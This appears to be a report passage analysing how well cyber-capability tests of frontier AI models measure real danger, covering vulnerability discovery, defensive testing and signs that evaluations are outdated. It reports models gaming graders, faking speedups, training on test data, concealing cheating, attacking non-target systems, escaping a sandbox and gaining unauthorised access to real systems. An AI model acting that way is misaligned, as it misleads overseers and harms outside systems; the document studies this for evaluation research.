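Models can also get points without using the skill a test is meant to measure. CAISI searched its old transcripts for such cases. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

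The share of attempts that succeeded by cheating varied widely between tests. It was at least 0.3% on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, because models there crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These are percentages of all attempts, so cheating accounts for a larger share of the successes. If a model scored 20% on such a test, 4.8 points would be almost a quarter of its score.

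NIST's *Background* to this work argues that when a model solves a task in a way the tester didn't intend, the score no longer measures the right thing, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the intent of the task can score lower than one that doesn't.

AISI found attempted cheating in all five models it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. An AI monitor read the models' transcripts and found, for example, that models had looked for solutions on the internet and attacked systems that were not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

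In one evaluation, a mistake by the testers made the task impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

It's unclear whether more capable models cheat more. In a study cited by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible versions of common tests and found that the more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend in its cyber tests and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal. The findings are compatible because the tests and models differed.

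GPT-6 Astra illustrates how training can matter. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to use it 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never tried and solved the real task in 1.3% of attempts. The more capable model cheated less here, but OpenAI warns that a test with two planted services provides little evidence about other situations.

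Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated its way to a result undetected. It worries that pressure to publish quickly will make it harder to review transcripts properly.

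### One model, three time horizons

A tester who catches a model cheating still has to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The tasks involved software rather than hacking, but a cyber test would raise the same question.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
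|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the recent doubling times that METR has measured for software, a gap that large would represent more than a year of progress.

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without the shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

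The wording of a test can also change the result. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model the same tasks with different wording and get different time horizons.

### When is a lower bound close enough?

OpenAI describes its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound on what the model might do, since better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's policy as calling the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound.

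The objection is right when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. It matters less once a model has passed a capability threshold, as GPT-6 Astra had when OpenAI rated it "Critical", because a better setup could only confirm the result.

When a model scores below the threshold, the developer has to compare the gap with how much the test could have missed. In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 points, so an attacker with 16 times the tester's budget would gain about 22 points from four more doublings. A model 10 points below the threshold could therefore reach it, but a larger budget alone may not be enough for a model 40 points below. If the last few doublings added nothing, the developer has a better reason to think that more tokens wouldn't help.

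A model's distance from a capability threshold is hard to state as a number. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes a model that can, among other things, develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, and no benchmark score corresponds to that. A developer can still say in advance which results would change its conclusion, then check how close the model comes to them when the test setup improves.

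The possible error is also easier to limit in some cases than in others. On a question-and-answer test, counting every refusal as a success gives a true ceiling. Scoring cheating first as a success and then as a failure gives a range, though it may be as wide as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can estimate the effect of a larger budget from the curve. They can't make a similar calculation for scaffolds, because they can't know how good the next one will be. There is currently no convincing limit on the error from covert sandbagging, at least for a model that can hide it as well as GPT-6 Astra.

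AISI wants testers to give policymakers an estimate of the most a model can do, instead of a single score at a fixed budget. It also asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which some don't do. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a tight limit.

Although METR trusted none of its three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. Such indirect evidence can be enough when a model seems far from the threshold, but it would be a poor basis for the same conclusion about a model close to it.

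## What can models do that the tests do not measure?

A larger budget or a better scaffold brings out more of the skill that a test measures, but neither can reveal a skill that the test leaves out. Most published cyber evaluations have an AI system work without human help against a target that nobody is guarding. Real attackers may face a security team, run thousands of agents or add their own expertise. Leaving out the security team makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but the tests also miss the danger added by extra agents and human expertise. Developers also publish much more about how well their models attack than about defensive skills such as repairing software and noticing intruders.

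### Networks with defenders

Zero Energy had no security team, but some smaller tests do include active defences. AgentCyberRange has honeypots, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models on PACEbench, a set of 32 environments. In three of them, a firewall filters requests to a vulnerable web application. According to the report's text, no model solved any of these three tasks, but in its published scores, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight MiniMax-M2.1 each solved one. Even if the scores are right, three tasks are too few to show how well models cope with defences.

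Irregular's short evasion tasks provide better evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on them 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra's success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was more than twice Sol's. If this pattern holds more widely, newer models have become much better at breaking into networks but no better at staying hidden in them. Tests without defenders would then exaggerate how much the danger to a well-guarded company has grown. Irregular may test this directly, since one possible addition it lists for FrontierCyber is detection pressure, which would require the model to reach its goal without setting off specified alerts.

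Many tests also give the model a hint that real attackers don't get, because the existence of the task implies that the target has a flaw. PACEbench includes groups of machines, and in most of these groups some machines have no flaw to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59% on single vulnerable machines and 37% on the groups, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 47% to 16%. Liu and colleagues found that models struggled to tell vulnerable services from secure ones and got stuck investigating the wrong machine.

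Both omissions make the danger to a well-defended organisation look larger than it is. But a test without defenders may be quite realistic for an organisation that nobody monitors, such as a small business without security staff.

### Industrial systems

AISI's Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial control systems, but it is a single range with a planted attack route. FrontierCyber covers phones and routers. Irregular lists embedded systems (the small computers inside other equipment) as a future addition.

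Some evidence already comes from real industrial software. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source projects includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Attacking a plant takes much more than a flaw in a library, because the attacker still has to reach the machine and understand the physical process it controls.

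It's hard to say whether this gap makes models look more or less capable than they are. Industrial equipment often runs for many years without updates, so tests on current software may understate how easily a model could break into it. But causing physical harm may require knowledge that no model has about a particular plant, and a range built from standard components would not show this requirement.

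### Thousands of attempts and cooperating agents

AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at a task, far fewer than an attacker can afford. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They asked each agent to focus on a different file to avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly. The search cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The most serious had been in the code for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

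Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. If the runs are independent, a tester who makes ten would find the flaw about 1% of the time, and an attacker who makes a thousand would find it about 63% of the time. Real runs are not independent in this way, especially when each examines a different file, but small tests still understate the danger from an attacker who can search on a large scale.

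Agents can also divide up the work and share what they learn. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports on AgentFlow, a program that repeatedly redesigns the scaffold around a group of agents to improve their results. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. The search ran on 192 AI chips for seven days. Few testers could repeat that for every new model, and a test that runs a single agent ten separate times cannot measure cooperation.

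### Help for novices and experts

Many testers use a cheaper substitute for controlled trials with people. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, use the Cybench puzzles a model solves by itself to estimate how much it could help human attackers. How misleading this method is depends on who the attacker is.

If a model can do the whole job, its score when working alone is a reasonable guide to what a novice could achieve with it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote without a comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, but it suggests that their lack of security training was no longer the main obstacle.

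A model's solo scores are a weaker guide to what experts can do with it, because experts can choose promising targets and notice when the model is wasting its time. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks by combining extra training with human expertise. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the pattern that skilled people get more out of a model than a standard test does. The lack of controlled trials with expert attackers therefore probably makes the danger from them look smaller than it is.

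### What models found in real software

The clearest evidence of abilities beyond the benchmarks came from searching real software for flaws. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the tests that Anthropic used to track its models, so the company turned to finding unknown flaws in everyday software. The model can't have memorized such flaws, and maintainers can fix them once they are told.

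Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another agent then checked whether the finding was real and important. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. Automated testing and human review had missed one of the flaws, in the video software FFmpeg, for 16 years.

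Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill and attributes it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because it wasn't specifically trained in security.

One of Anthropic's internal tests did measure the change. A model attacks about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. The test could show a large improvement because the older models had rarely reached the upper levels.

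Finding a flaw is still easier than exploiting it. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in software that separates customers' programs on shared computers, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic also thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

### How many of the finds were real?

Anthropic's dashboard shows how much work remains after a model reports a possible flaw. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* provides the May figures. The November figures come from Anthropic, and their total also includes findings by other Claude models.

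| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94% confirmation rate may not apply to the roughly 31,600 possible flaws that the outside firms had not reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November, partly because many reported findings were duplicates of others on the list.

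The severity ratings were less reliable. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, deserved one of those two ratings. A count of severe flaws based on the model's ratings would therefore have been much too high.

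The security company VulnCheck also found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's public record before Anthropic reported them. These patches support the claim that the flaws were real, but show how slow review reduces the benefit of finding them.

Other developers' models have also contributed to discoveries. OpenAI reports that its researchers used Daybreak Red, its AI system for advanced security research, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could combine them to escape one of the engine's protective layers. The case shows that researchers and models working together can find unknown flaws in very widely used software, which benchmarks that test models alone don't measure. It doesn't show what the models could have done without the researchers.

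Many attacks use flaws that are already public, though unknown flaws attract the most attention. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws with a published patch that many devices have not yet installed. It describes these flaws as in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones (zero-days), because the patch helps attackers locate the flaw. Tests on known flaws, such as ExploitGym, are therefore more relevant to everyday attacks than their contamination problems might suggest. Faster attackers also leave companies less time to install each patch, and a pass rate alone doesn't measure that speed.

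### Finding flaws is easier to measure than fixing them

By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them through Anthropic's programme. OpenAI had already shifted its emphasis from finding flaws to patching them in June, when its *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools to automate the whole patching process. But the published figures still mostly describe discovery and attack.

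OpenAI's latest security model shows this imbalance. *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. The model also reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. These figures don't count any patches the model wrote.

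The Linux result also suggests that a benchmark can understate progress in practice. With the same research scaffold, GPT-6 Cyber built 5.7 times as many working exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol, which built 166. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, about 1.5 times the 32.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of Sol with fewer restrictions. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, which would limit how far any score can rise and explain some of the difference.

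Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because of concern that attackers would misuse it.

Patching is harder to score than attacking. An attack succeeds once the model obtains the flag, while a good patch has to stop the attack without breaking the software. Liu and colleagues built a test around this problem, in which one AI agent attacks a web application and another repairs it. For *N* vulnerabilities, the defender's score is:

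D = (number of cases in which the attack fails and the service still works) / *N*

Without the second condition, a model could get full marks by switching the application off. Even with it, the score depends on the attacking agent, which gets at most 30 turns. A patch that stops this agent may fail against a stronger model, or against someone who finds another way to reach the same flaw. A defensive score can therefore become too optimistic over time, even if the patch and the test stay the same.

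### Detecting intrusions

OpenAI offers its security models to defenders for investigating threats, improving detection and supporting the response to attacks. But on a page for these customers, OpenAI illustrates the models' performance with an attack test, The Last Ones. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the test in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Knowing how intruders behave may help a model spot them, but this result doesn't show that it does.

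Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't measure detection either. A useful test would need realistic records of ordinary activity, which most companies have good reasons to keep private. It would also need to mix harmful and harmless events in realistic proportions to show how many alarms would be false. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intrusion. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless events, the same model would be 99.5% accurate.

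Users' reports are encouraging but hard to compare. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a system for fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenAI reports that this took less than a day, while the firm estimated that building the system by hand would take at least several weeks. Nobody built the same system without the model for comparison, and the engineers set the goals and refined the instructions.

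### Proving that code is safe

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones that testing can miss. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously required years of expert work. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing project, and that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

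A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains the method. The team automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would crash the compiled program. Such a proof covers every input up to that limit, whereas fuzzing tries only a large sample. A proof-checking program verifies each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

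This is strong evidence of defensive ability, and probably the best available, because the checker leaves little room for luck or generous grading. But it isn't a benchmark, and to compare another model with Claude, a tester would have to give it the same libraries and budget and record failures as well as proofs.

A proof also covers only the property someone chose to state. A library proven never to crash may still accept a forged certificate. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but independent evidence supports their concern.

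Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that asks models to write programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. A model can fail such an entry because it followed the intended task instead of the faulty specification, or pass by proving something that nobody wanted. With about half the entries in doubt, CLEVER scores are not a sound basis for comparing models.

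### Why defence gets less attention

Defensive tests are scarce partly because they are hard to score, but also because of developers' policies. Capability thresholds describe harm that a model could cause, so a developer needs offensive tests to decide whether to release the model. No threshold requires a developer to measure how well its model repairs software.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need to master offensive AI in controlled settings before attackers do, and calls for benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack. Those benchmarks would fill several gaps in offensive testing, but defenders would still need to know whether a model can use what it has learned to write a patch or build a reliable alarm.

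It's hard to estimate how much a new model changes the overall risk without measuring how much it helps defenders. Offensive scores alone overstate the danger if defenders can use the same model to remove flaws first. They understate it if the model finds flaws much faster than people can patch them, because any attacker who finds an unpatched flaw can use it. The 12% patching rate gives some reason to worry that patching will fall behind, at least in the short term.

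### The case that tests overstate the danger

Riegler and colleagues argue that current measurements exaggerate harm and attribute to the model abilities that belong to the whole system around it. They base each criticism on an experiment.

In the first, five copies of a very small model tried to get harmful answers from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They made 225 attempts on each, asking for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with hacking into a computer. An AI judge rated 40% of the attempts on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read all of those responses and found no usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 60.9% of attempts as successful and the researcher 45.8%. The judge had often mistaken a well-organised refusal for a helpful answer.

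The exact figures depend on one person's judgement. Two automated graders scored every response using published rules that gave credit for partial compliance, which the researcher had not done. They rated 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful, and both rated GPT-4o as much worse. The original judge had therefore exaggerated the harm from Claude and hidden most of the difference between the two models.

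In the second experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. A small model found all nine when it worked inside a scaffold with hand-written search patterns, prepared test inputs and a tool for detecting memory errors. Without the hand-written parts, the model caused no crashes and pointed to only two of the flawed lines. Almost all of the ability came from the scaffold, so a score of nine out of nine would greatly overstate what the model can do alone.

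The researchers had improved the system over five versions using the same nine flaws, and they acknowledge that a perfect score on one target with planted flaws is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software. They give more weight to the gap between the two setups. They also cite AgentFlow's finding that the same model scored between 20% and 80% on 89 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

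The discoveries in real software support part of this argument. Human reviewers lowered many of Mythos Preview's severity ratings, much as Riegler's reviewer rejected the successes the AI judge had reported. Anthropic's results also depended on tools that detect memory errors and on outside firms that checked the reports. An attacker would not need all of this, but someone would still have to decide which findings were worth using.

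But the real finds also show that the model matters a great deal. Riegler and colleagues kept a small model fixed and changed the scaffold, and they say they can't tell whether a larger model would have closed the gap by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI instead kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model, so a better scaffold can't explain the improvements they saw. Mythos Preview found its flaws with the same simple scaffold that Anthropic had used for earlier models. GPT-6 Cyber built 948 Linux exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same scaffold.

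The first experiment doesn't apply directly to most hacking tests either, because it measured whether an AI judge could recognise harmful text. Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges instead use a program to check for a specific result, such as a stolen file. The program can make mistakes, but it won't count a refusal as a success.

The sensitivity to scaffolds can also make tests understate the danger, and Riegler and colleagues accept that a developer's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. They note that even if good scaffolds require rare expertise, the most serious attackers already have it, and anyone can copy a published scaffold. In Anthropic's case, the scaffold was simple enough to require little expertise.

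## Which signs show that a developer's picture is out of date?

A developer would need better tests than it has to measure directly how far its tests lag behind its model, so it has to rely on indirect signs. Published results contain several, but each also has a harmless explanation that the developer needs to check.

### Signs in the scores

The clearest sign is a score near the maximum. Besides its hacking tests, Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not yet dramatically speed up AI research. A model that failed the tasks probably lacked skills it would need to do so. Mythos Preview exceeded every score that represented four or eight hours of human work, so Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer showed that its models were below the threshold. It did not run them for Mythos 5.1 in September.

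Some of these tasks stopped being useful even though they have no maximum score. In one, the model makes a program run faster, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Claude Opus 4.6. The task could still rank the two models, but Anthropic had set no threshold beyond 40 hours that a model might fail to reach. The ranking was also uncertain, because Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. As with any saturated test, passing the highest threshold doesn't prove that the model has the dangerous ability.

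Another sign is a success rate that is still rising when the model reaches its token limit, which makes the score only a lower bound. An outside tester saw this with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and expected larger token limits to improve its results further. A success rate that levels off can still mislead, because a fault in the test may have caused it to level off. Anthropic discovered that its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even those that could handle a million. It reran the affected research tests for Opus 4.6 and its conclusions stood, but it could not have known that without rerunning them.

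An error bar with no upper limit shows that the test has run out of tasks the model fails. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, for example, it could say only that the model's time horizon exceeded 270 hours. A lopsided error bar may be a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic published these values in September 2026:

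| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Distance to lower end | Distance to upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

For all three models, the interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it. A likely reason is that few benchmarks are hard enough to limit the estimate from above, a shortage Anthropic had already described for Mythos Preview. The intervals may still be too narrow. Anthropic gets them by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how the index changes when some tests are removed, but not how it would change if a harder test were added. But a wide interval doesn't always mean a strong model, since having little data also widens it.

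A model can also exceed the forecast trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did on AISI's time horizons. Testers who planned their next tests around the old trend will have made them too easy, even if the jump turns out to be isolated.

### Signs from a second look

When a later checkpoint succeeds where an earlier one failed, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, the earlier result no longer describes the model. But the difference may also come from luck or from the test software. When Anthropic updated its software for a virology test in 2026, the order of two models changed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, though a reader who saw only one pair of scores might have.

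Outside testers sometimes find what a developer's own tests missed. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but the model still got past a barrier that the test's builders had relied on.

Other signs may already be in a developer's own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The models ran without cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in another company's test environment gave them internet access. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic found the incidents only in a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

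That review covered 141,006 runs, so Anthropic found about one incident for every 47,000 runs. This is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, period and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Incidents found by outsiders are also weak evidence of frequency, because they depend on where somebody happened to look.

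Finally, a model may solve a test in a way the test's builders did not foresee. On Zero Energy, this was a sign of real ability, because the Astra models built their own tools. In Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview cheated by moving one program's work outside the timed section to make it look faster. In another task, it cheated by training its forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected attempts, and people checked every top score.

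Both kinds of surprise show that the builders underestimated what the model might try, and only the transcript reveals which kind it was.

### A general index as an alarm

Individual tests saturate or break, so Anthropic also tracks the AECI for changes in slope. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Like the Cyber-ECI, it can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests. OpenAI has its own index, the OECI.

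Anthropic plots the index against release dates and keeps only the models that set a new high. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and compares them:

slope ratio = points gained per month after the breakpoint / points gained per month before it

A ratio of 1 means that progress continues at its old pace. With Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. Anthropic also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

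Such an alarm is hard to interpret at first because one jump and a lasting acceleration look the same until more models come out. Suppose the index normally rises 1.5 points a month, and a model released three months after the last one gains 9 points instead of the expected 4.5. The ratio of the new slope to the old one is then 2. If later models return to gaining 1.5 points a month, nine months later the total gain is 22.5 points over 12 months, or about 1.9 a month, and the ratio falls to 1.25.

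By September, Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old trend line as other recent models of its class. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably raised the line once, without making later progress faster. It did not have this evidence when it had to judge the alarm in April.

In April, Anthropic's biggest worry was that AI might be speeding up its own development, but it gave several reasons for thinking otherwise. The people behind the advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. The interviews were the most direct evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check, since the details of the research are secret.

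A general capability index is a poor way to detect gains in hacking skill. Mythos 5.1 scores only 1.25 points above Opus 5 on one such index, the AECI, and their intervals mostly overlap. Yet Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 substantially better on almost every cyber test it reported. A developer watching only the AECI could have missed the difference. An index made of cyber benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, would be better at detecting it.

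### What staff and experts notice

In April, Anthropic asked 18 people in an internal survey about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the scaffold. For the previous model, such numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the answers with the participants. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold the discussions.

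Outside reviewers had already found this kind of evidence too weak. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the case for calling the risk "very low" in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the text, and METR (2026) recommends reading its original review, which covers the version Anthropic first sent.

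Follow-up questions can introduce bias. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff said that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they first seemed or different in kind. It acknowledges that it focused on positive claims. A developer that rechecks only the alarming answers will usually become less alarmed, even if some of the reassuring answers were also wrong.

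Experts also disagree. Three chemistry experts rated, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone cause serious harm. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With so few experts, replacing one could change the overall assessment.

### What internal use reveals

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the system card came out. The company concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, based more on this daily use than on any test. In one case, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished speeding up a program. Most of them reran the same code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded one lucky result as a new best. A test that counts only the best time would have rewarded this behavior.

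Developers learn less about a model's hacking ability from internal use. Staff mostly give the model research and engineering work, so they may never see a new ability to break into networks.

Anthropic has also built a test called CoBench from past work. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they were at an earlier date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

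According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which leaves more room to measure progress but lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular. Its lead over Mythos 5 is therefore probably larger than it looks. Model 2 was far ahead on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress by thezvi's estimate, so it helps to watch more than one indicator.

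CoBench scores can also be misleading. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have ended its investigations sooner.

Automated monitors also search records of internal use for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 before people review about 50 cases a week, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. These monitors look for misconduct, so a model that becomes much better at an authorised task won't necessarily trigger them.

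### Repeated tests and recorded forecasts

Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training and considers both the trend across them and the release candidate's results. For its biological tests of Mythos Preview, it reported the highest score any checkpoint reached. Studies with human experts take too long to repeat for every checkpoint, so Anthropic runs them on an earlier one and uses automated scores to argue that the earlier checkpoint is about as capable as the final one. That argument weakens as the automated tests saturate, because two checkpoints that both score near 100% look equally capable even if they aren't.

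The indices, surveys, reviews of internal use and repeated tests are all documented practices, at least at Anthropic. There is much less public evidence of anyone recording forecasts before a test, so that is better described as a recommendation. AISI was surprised by the Zero Energy result, and a probability written down in advance would have shown how far off its expectations were.

Suppose testers give a new model a 10% chance of passing each of four tests, and it passes three. If the forecasts were right and the tests were independent, the model would pass at least three about once in 270 times (4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.4%). The testers would have good reason to doubt their picture of the model. But one new skill may help with all four tests, so the result could be less surprising than the calculation suggests. Testers would also need to record their forecasts over several releases,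 because a single wrong forecast can be bad luck.

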